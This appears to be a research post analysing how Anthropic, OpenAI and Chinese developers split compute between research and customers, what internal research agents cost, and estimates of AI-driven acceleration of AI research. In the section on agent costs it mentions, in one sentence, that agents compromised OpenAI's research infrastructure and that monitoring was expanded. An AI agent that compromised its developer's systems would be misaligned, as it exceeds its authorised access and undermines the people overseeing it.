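Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published more detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI found from these accounts that MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. The table compares how the two companies divided their compute spending with how Anthropic and OpenAI divided theirs.

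| Developer and period | Total | Research, development and other uses | Customers or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Compute expense | At least 62% | At most 38% (paying only) |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Compute expense, $8.9 billion | At least 73% | At most 27% (paying only) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Compute spending | About 75% | About 25% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Compute spending | About 50% | About 50% |
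| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Research and inference compute, $180 million | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Research and inference compute, $192 million | 95% | 5% |

Z.ai has the highest research share in the table, at 95%, but its revenue for the period was only $27 million. A company with few customers needs little compute to serve them, so its research share will be high even if its research budget is modest. Anthropic's non-customer spending in the first half of 2026 was about 35 times Z.ai's in the first half of 2025.

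Anthropic seems to have moved towards research while OpenAI moved towards its users, but part of the gap in the table comes from how free users are counted. OpenAI's inference figure covers its products for around one billion people, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic's covers only paying customers. If Anthropic's free users took another 10% of its compute in early 2026, its figure for all users would be up to 37%. Anthropic would still look more focused on research than OpenAI was in 2025, though by a smaller margin.

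Epoch AI's compute totals leave out the chips that serve customers who use Claude or ChatGPT through another company's cloud service, such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock. Epoch AI estimates that including these chips would raise both Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 by roughly a quarter. If Anthropic's own total were 100 units, with 38 serving paying customers, and cloud companies used another 25 units to run Claude, the share serving customers would rise from 38% to about 50% (63 of 125 units). The 38% figure is more useful for studying Anthropic's choices, because a developer doesn't control the chips on which a cloud company serves its models. The 50% figure better reflects how much compute worldwide is running Claude for customers.

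Companies can also compare very differently on spending than on computing capacity. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, but according to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic ended the year with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, more than 70% of OpenAI's 1.9. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its compute late in the year. Chips that arrived in December would add little to the year's bill but count in full towards year-end capacity.

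Research's share of compute can also differ between dollars and chip-hours, because some chip-hours cost more than others. About half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went to the expensive short-term capacity described earlier. If a short-term chip-hour cost 50% more than a long-term one, that capacity would be 51% of the bill but only 41% of the chip-hours. If Anthropic had used all of it for research, the research share would be ten percentage points higher in dollars than in hours.

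A company can record the cost of training a model when it pays for the training, or amortise it, which means spreading it over the period in which it sells the model. The choice changes research's share of recorded spending, even though the chips do the same work. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a training run in December, then $3 billion serving the new model and $1 billion on experiments the following year. If it records the training cost in December, research makes up $1 billion of the second year's $4 billion, or 25%. If it moves the training cost into the second year, when customers use the model, research and training make up $3 billion of $6 billion, or 50%. The choice has less effect for a developer whose research compute goes mostly to experiments, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

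The most serious gap for this topic is the lack of separate figures for internal inference. Anthropic's research spending includes the inference used by its research agents and by its staff when Claude writes software for the next training run. Developers also use models to generate training data, which could count as either inference or training. All of this can correctly be classed as research and development, so a research share of 73% could describe a company with very few agents and very large training runs, or one where agents use a large part of the compute.

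### Measuring internal and external inference separately

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a compute-distribution metric that would help close this gap because it counts internal inference as a separate category.

The invented figures below describe two developers whose paying customers use 27% of all compute.

| Share of all compute | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 27% | 27% |
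| Serving free users | 3% | 13% |
| Internal inference | 10% | 35% |
| Training, experiments and evaluation | 60% | 25% |

In accounts that report only the cost of serving paying customers, both developers would have 73% left over. The metric shows that Developer A uses one unit of inference internally for every three it gives to users, while Developer B uses nearly as much internally as it gives to users. An extra hour for a research agent would also be a much smaller change for Developer B, which already runs so many.

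Chan and colleagues consider this metric relatively straightforward for companies to track. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that independent organisations estimate what they can from public sources. Confidential reporting would protect commercially sensitive information, but an industry total could hide a large change at one company if another company's figure moved in the opposite direction. Public estimates are unlikely to reveal such a change, because they depend on figures such as revenue, margins and chip counts, and outsiders can't identify internal inference from these without the developer's own records.

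The paper also recommends that companies read the metric alongside others, including the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. In a case like Developer B's, if internal inference had doubled while the research staff stayed the same size, more automation would be a likely explanation. If the staff had doubled too, each researcher might be using the same amount of AI as before.

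### What the research share says about marginal value

A company that spends 73% of its compute on things other than paying customers does not necessarily value research more than customers. That share describes how the company divided all of its compute, while the decision to run one more agent depends on the value of one more hour of compute.

Suppose a developer has C hours of compute and uses r of them for research, leaving C − r for customers. Let V(r) be the total value it expects from research and S(C − r) the total value it gets from customers. If each extra hour in a given use is worth less than the one before, the total is greatest where

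V′(r) = S′(C − r).

The left side is the value of one more hour of research, and the right side is the value of one more hour for customers. If they differed, the developer could gain by moving an hour to the more valuable use.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 hours of compute to divide. The first hour of research is worth $10, and each further hour is worth 8 cents less than the one before. The first hour for customers is worth $14, and each further hour is worth 40 cents less. The best division gives research 75 hours and customers 25, because the next hour is then worth $4 in either use. Research gets three times as much compute because its value falls more slowly as the developer adds hours, even though the average hour of research is worth only $7, compared with $9 for customers.

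If a developer has divided its compute well and given research a large share, many hours of research were worth at least as much as the customer use they displaced. The size of that share doesn't measure how much the next hour of research would be worth.

Changes over time show where a developer put its additional compute. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's annualized compute spending rose by about $11.1 billion between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Paying customers accounted for about $2.2 billion of the increase, or 20%, if compute was all of the cost of revenue in both periods. In the illustration for OpenAI, inference took 125 of the 200 units added between 2024 and 2025, or about 63%. Most of Anthropic's new compute therefore went to research and other internal or free uses, while most of OpenAI's went to serving users. The periods differ and OpenAI's figure includes free users,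 but the gap is large.

During the first half of 2026, Anthropic limited how much some customers could use Claude. If it could have moved research compute to those customers and chose not to, it presumably valued the research at least as much as the business it gave up. But the March limits cost it little immediate revenue, so the research need not have been worth much to justify the choice. The choice therefore does not establish the value of an hour of research.

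The division may also reflect old decisions. A developer contracts for compute months or years before using it, and may have expected more or fewer customers than it got. Fixed research budgets can also delay shifting compute to a more valuable use. In either case, the value of an extra hour of compute could differ between research and customers for some time, and readers couldn't tell from the published share.

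Finally, a developer may value research for reasons other than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Such a company could reasonably choose research over a more profitable use of the same chips. Outsiders would need to know what the agents and experiments produce, as well as how much compute they use, to estimate what another hour of research is worth.

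## How much inference internal research agents use

Company accounts don't show internal inference separately, but in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their internal agents. OpenAI gives running time and the list price of the tokens, and Anthropic gives numbers of agents and decisions, so estimating compute costs from either requires some assumptions.

### Agent hours and token use at OpenAI

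OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this is 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. The ratio was below one before June, so it at least tripled in about eleven weeks.

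OpenAI doesn't explain whether an agent counts as running while it waits for a training job to finish. It is also unclear whether the 3.1 includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task. Jungco says it does, but OpenAI mentions including them only in a different figure, the number of agents a researcher has running at the same time. If subagents count, an agent that works for an hour alongside five subagents could add six agent-hours to the total. OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and infrastructure staff. Its figures also miss some agent use because its tools change so quickly.

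Use varies widely between researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, valued at API prices, the per-token rates OpenAI charges outside programmers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the median in late March at $14 a day, so it rose more than 40-fold in under five months. Heavy use extends beyond the research organisation. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the top 1% of daily users across the company regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day out of Codex, its coding agent. That takes two or three agents running nonstop, or seven or eight running during office hours.

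With use this uneven, the average is well above the median. One researcher in ten uses at least $7,000 a day and another four in ten use at least $600, so the average must be at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940,

even if the other half use nothing. The true figure is probably much higher. If use follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern when a few people account for much of a total, the median and the 90th percentile determine the average:

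σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92, and average = $600 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $3,800 a day.

### The $2.5 million researcher

Tunguz converts the $7,000 a day into $2.5 million a year for a top user. OpenAI gives no annual figure. The arithmetic is correct ($7,000 × 365 is $2.56 million), but it assumes that the researcher's agents use as much inference every day of the year as on a busy weekday in August. Over 250 working days, the total would be $1.75 million.

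Tunguz also treats this as money that OpenAI spends, but OpenAI valued the tokens at list price. OpenAI says it did so for the median, and it almost certainly did the same for the 90th percentile. Serving the tokens probably cost it far less. If serving cost 15% of list price, in line with Anthropic's 85% gross margin, a researcher who used $2.5 million of tokens a year at list price would cost OpenAI about $380,000 a year in inference.

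OpenAI pays for most of its chips whether or not its researchers use them. A company that buys tokens from OpenAI pays only for what it uses, so Tunguz's term for this inference, "pure OPEX" (operating expense), fits that company but not OpenAI.

The list price still helps estimate opportunity cost, since OpenAI forgoes roughly that much if it is turning away customers who would pay API prices. If OpenAI had spare chips or could rent more, the cost would be lower, so $2.5 million is near the top of the range for one year of such a researcher's agents.

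### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, counts agents instead of hours. It reports that roughly 30,000 agents run at once on the company's most-used internal platform, and that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August. A decision is presumably a point at which an agent chooses its next action.

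Many of these agents probably do no research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) describes agents spreading through the whole company, helping staff close sales and process contracts. But the 30,000 figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms.

Dividing the number of decisions by the number of agents gives a rough idea of how busy the agents are. If 30,000 agents ran throughout August, they ran for a total of 22.3 million hours, and each made an average of about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. A model can often choose and write out its next step much faster than that. Either the agents spend a lot of time waiting, or 30,000 is the number at busy times and the average is lower.

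There is good evidence that agents spend time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An agent uses hardly any inference while it waits for a reply, though it may still be counted as running.

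Wilmers and colleagues also report that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. This is nearly twice OpenAI's ratio, but Anthropic's ratio covers only interactive agents across the whole company, while OpenAI's covers most kinds of coding agent in one organisation. The two ratios therefore don't show which company uses agents more heavily.

### An annual bill for the fleet

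To estimate the compute cost of 30,000 agents, we need the cost of an agent-hour. One estimate comes from a safety research project that Anthropic described in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the project used 800 agent-hours and roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour.

If an average of 30,000 agents ran continuously for a year, each using as much compute per hour as the agents in the April project, they would run for a total of 262.8 million hours and cost $5.9 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or $39.5 billion at an annual rate, so the agents would account for 15% of its compute spending.

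The Next Web doesn't specify whether the $18,000 is a list price or Anthropic's own cost. If it is a list price, and serving costs 15% of that price, an agent-hour costs Anthropic about $3.40 and the fleet costs $0.9 billion a year, or 2% of the compute bill.

OpenAI's figures provide a second source for the cost of an agent-hour. Dividing its average use per researcher by 24.8 agent-hours gives at least $38 an hour at list price, or about $150 if use is lognormally distributed. The table applies all three hourly costs to Anthropic's fleet and shows each result's share of Anthropic's compute bill in brackets.

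| List price of an agent-hour | Fleet per year at list price | Fleet per year at serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| $22.50 (Anthropic's April project) | $5.9 billion (15%) | $0.9 billion (2%) |
| $38 (OpenAI, lowest possible average) | $10.0 billion (25%) | $1.5 billion (4%) |
| $150 (OpenAI, lognormal average) | $39.4 billion (100%) | $5.9 billion (15%) |

At $150 an hour, the list-price figure would use up Anthropic's entire compute bill, which is impossible because it would leave nothing for customers or training. List prices include a profit margin and the compute bill doesn't, so only the serving-cost column is comparable with the bill. By that measure, the fleet uses between 2% and 15% of Anthropic's compute. The 15% figure also applies if the $18,000 was already Anthropic's own cost.

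The 15% ratio of serving cost to list price is uncertain. Some customers pay less than list price, and the cost of revenue includes more than compute, so the true ratio for the same models could be lower. It could be higher if internal agents run on larger models than most customers use. The number of agents matters just as much. If 30,000 is a peak and the average is half that, every figure in the table halves. If the fleet keeps growing as fast as OpenAI's did over the summer, a full year's bill would be several times higher than an estimate based on August's numbers.

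The list-price column shows roughly what customers would pay for the same inference. At $22.50 an hour, the fleet's inference would bring in about 9% as much as Anthropic's total revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic probably couldn't sell that much extra inference without lowering its prices, so the revenue it forgoes by running the whole fleet is probably smaller than the list price suggests.

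### What makes one agent use more than another

The gap between $22.50 and $150 is plausible because the amount of computation in an agent-hour varies, and much depends on how long the agent has been working. An agent normally keeps a record of its task so far, and the model rereads it before each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million tokens over 100 steps and about 40 million over 200, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the reading. Developers avoid much of this work by storing the results of earlier reading, but the cost of a long task still rises faster than its number of steps. OpenAI reports that its researchers are giving agents more long tasks than before.

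Running several attempts in parallel saves time but uses more compute. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others. Running attempts one after another until one works takes 3.3 attempts on average. Starting four at once gives a 76% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.7⁴), but all four use compute even if the first would have been enough, so the average rises 58%, to 5.3 attempts per success. A developer in a hurry may consider the time saved well worth the extra compute.

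Failed attempts also add to the cost, since an agent that succeeds one time in three uses three attempts' worth of inference for each result. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Tunguz misreads this as a 50% scrap rate. The tasks succeeded, and an intervention may be a one-line correction that wastes very little of the agent's work. The figure is therefore a better measure of how much human attention agents need than of how much inference they waste.

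Monitoring an agent can take very little compute or as much as running the agent. A monitor that reads the finished record of the 100-step task once takes in 200,000 tokens, about 2% of what the agent read. If it rereads the whole record before approving each step, it reads as much as the agent does, although a smaller model could do this with less compute. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, so its inference per agent may have risen even if the agents aren't doing more research.

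### The experiments that agents launch

None of these estimates covers all the spending a research agent causes. *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that companies track token costs because these appear on the invoice, but agents also use other company resources. For a research agent, the main additional resource is experiment compute.

Suppose an agent spends eight hours supervising a training run on 64 accelerators, at $2.50 per chip-hour. The experiment costs $1,280. The agent's own inference costs $180 at $22.50 an hour, or $27 at $3.40 an hour, so the experiment costs between 7 and 47 times as much as the agent. But if the agent tests its idea on a single accelerator for the same eight hours, the experiment costs $20, less than the agent's inference. The comparison also requires valuing both in the same way, because pricing the agent at list and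 the experiment at cost makes experiments look relatively cheap.

The experiments in Anthropic's April project must have been small. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $22.50 would rent only nine accelerators per agent for an hour, even if the agents' tokens had cost nothing. A project that trains small models is probably a poor guide to research on the largest ones.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the ratio for the company as a whole. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for purposes other than serving paying customers. At the third-quarter rate of spending, that share would be $28.8 billion a year. If inference for internal agents accounts for $0.9 billion to $5.9 billion of that, the rest is 4 to 31 times as much. The rest includes serving free users, the final training runs for new models, and experiments started by people, so the ratio for experiments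 launched by agents is almost certainly lower.

A developer could directly measure how much experiment compute its agents use per chip-hour of inference if it recorded which agent started which job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes logs that do this. Each entry for internal inference would link to the research jobs it launched, and each research job would link back to the agent that started it. The developer could then divide the total chip-hours of those jobs by the total chip-hours of agent inference.

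The result would still depend on what counts as inference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the results. Dean and Larsen count these attempts as internal inference, so an agent that launches such a training run could appear to cause mostly inference, even though the attempts are part of the experiment.

Adding agents doesn't always increase the compute used for experiments. If the experiment budget is fixed in advance, an extra agent's training run only displaces another experiment. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so agents may explain only part of the rise.

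In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its newest models, for security reasons. Over the following week, the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Those assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, enough to take up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently found other uses for most of the chips before anyone moved them to serving customers. But a week is too short to show what happens when a developer plans its next data centre. If it expects to run many more agents, it may also set aside more chips for their experiments. The full cost of an extra agent would then include both the chips that run it and the chips for its experiments.

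## How much internal agents speed up research

A developer that gives up sales to run research agents hopes to have better models sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much more their staff produce with agents and how often the agents succeed, but neither figure measures how fast the models improve. A team can write several times as much code and still wait weeks for the experiment that tests it. The most direct public estimate of how fast the models improve is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

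### Code, experiments and staff estimates

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done, and the time a person would have needed for that work overstates how much it speeds up the development of the next model. In April, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

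Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has considered what so much code implies about research. If the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. Take someone who used to spend half the week coding and half on everything else, and whose results each need both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time at all, that person could finish only twice as many results, and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI is speeding up the rest of the job too, or that researchers now write more code for each result. The second is quite plausible now that code is so cheap. (Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his modelling.)

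Staff estimates are a more relevant measure. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes the extra cleanup work, but respondents still had to judge how long they would have taken without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey, cited in Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times.

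OpenAI's researchers are also writing more code and running a record number of experiments. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research than the number of lines of code, but it counts a trivial test the same as a decisive one. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. Its count of agent-workdays is an even weaker guide to progress. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an agent's hours count whether or not it discovers anything.

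### How often agents succeed

In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. Staff may change what they ask for as they learn what the agent can do, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

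OpenAI's November figures show that agents still perform unevenly. Without human help, they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If the outcomes were independent, a project that needed one task of each type would succeed at both unaided only about 20% of the time.

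The need for human help still limits how much work the agents can do. More than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help at least once. One researcher can keep 24 agents busy if each four-hour task needs ten minutes of the researcher's attention, but only four if each task needs an hour.

In measurements published in September, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures, which are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, are good evidence that Claude's role is growing, but they don't measure research speed. If people had previously done all the work and Claude's share now took no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be lower, because part of Claude's share may be work that people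 would have skipped, or higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

Agents do best when people set the goal and decide how to score the results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In the April safety project described earlier, two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while Claude agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

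Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, asking each model what it would do next. A judge that knew how each session ended preferred the suggestion of the best model in November 2025 to the researcher's 51% of the time. For the best model in April 2026, the figure was 64%. The results show improvement from one model to the next, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

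Tests with clear scores can also overstate what agents can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark predictions with companies' internal data on the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would take. Benchmark scores predict lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also finds that the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

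### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids some of these problems because it starts from the models that the research produced. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

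The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's best scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times, and it offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

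Part of the rise could come from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a one-off improvement and the underlying rate staying the same, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the same data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If so, research has still accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

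METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. That multiplier would be about 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it is 3 times. All these multipliers are well below the gains staff report for their own work.

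Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that the redacted parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report would probably still leave a good deal of uncertainty.

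Anthropic had made its own estimate in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that month's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

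A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but the number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

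The speed-up seems to have surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's estimate. The result applies only to well-specified tasks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that models could get rapidly better at optimising AI training without getting much better at broader work. The developer would then do research faster but have little more to sell.

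### TasteVal: more thinking for each experiment

An agent can also speed up research by choosing experiments that yield more information for the same compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which they call experimental taste, in *TasteVal*. Each of the eight tasks gives a model a research problem with a clear numerical score. To avoid giving away a real task, they describe an example that is not in the benchmark, in which the model must select 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion so that a small language model trained on them does well in nine languages.

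The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes all the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so that differences in coding skill don't affect the results. Two monitors check that the Coder doesn't make research decisions and that neither agent passes on information it shouldn't. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data, but its final result depends on a hidden set.

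A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher's own tokens don't count towards the 40 hours, so it can think between experiments without using up that allowance. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work with the same Coder under the same limits. They used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

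They define a model's compute multiplier as

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU-hours the model needs to reach it.

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. The run that finished with the lower score is counted as taking its full 40 hours. If the model first reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, and any progress in its remaining 20 hours doesn't change that. If the expert first reaches the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

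Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much compute the model used, has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models have quickly become better at matching an expert's result with less compute, but have improved more slowly at surpassing it.

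#### Four inference settings

To find out how much extra inference helps, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. They added a fourth setting, ReAct-Super-Think, which uses maximum effort and also prevents the model from going idle until it has generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment has finished. The comparison covers six of the eight tasks.

The multiplier rose at each step. The last step, from maximum effort to ReAct-Super-Think, multiplied it by 1.38 and raised total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so six tasks aren't enough to rule out no gain. At the recent rate of progress, model development would take about 1.4 months to produce a gain of 1.38. In the transcripts, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, listed conditions for stopping it early, and searched the literature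 much more widely.

Judging by the paper's cost figures, this extra thinking would probably cost more than it saves on one GPU. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 for inference and GPU time together, and ReAct-Super-Think cost 42% more, or about $400. Opus 5.0 at maximum effort must then have cost about $262, so the extra thinking added nearly $140. A multiplier of 1.38 reduces the GPU time needed for the same result from 40 hours to 29. At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, the 11 hours saved are worth about $28 on one GPU.

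At list prices, the extra inference cost five times as much as the experiment compute it saved. But each experiment used only one GPU. The same inference would save more than it cost if it cut the same share of time from experiments that used more than five GPUs. A developer that can serve the tokens at 15% of list price would spend about $21 on the inference and save money even on one-GPU experiments, provided the chips running the inference had no better use.

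#### How far the results carry over

TasteVal's problems are tidier than those in a developer's own research, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The human experts had the scoring method, which put the model at a disadvantage.

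The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problem to study. None of the 540 official model submissions introduced a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any human submission, so TasteVal gives no evidence about whether humans or models are more likely to come up with a major new idea. The best human experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment.

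The multiplier measures time on fixed hardware, so a multiplier of 2 means that one GPU reaches the same result in half the time. It doesn't mean that a company could halve its cluster, because a large cluster runs many experiments at once, and an agent can't use the results of one to improve another that is already running.

### When more agents stop helping

A production function, an economist's formula for how inputs combine into output, makes it easier to see when extra agents are worth running. Let R be the pace of research, L the amount of agent labour and E the amount of experiment compute, with all three equal to 1 at the developer's starting point. One common form is

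R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. It is close to 1 if agents can work out most results by reasoning and run only the experiments they are unsure about, and well below zero if every idea needs its own chip time. The formula leaves out human researchers, which assumes their number stays the same, and gives the two inputs equal weight at the start.

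Suppose the developer adds agents but keeps experiment compute at 1. If agents and experiments substitute well, with ρ = 0.5, the formula becomes R = (½√L + ½)². If they substitute badly, with ρ = −1, it becomes R = 2L ÷ (L + 1).

| Agent labour (L), with experiment compute fixed at 1 | Pace if the two substitute well (ρ = 0.5) | Pace if they substitute badly (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
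| 2 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30.25 | 1.98 |

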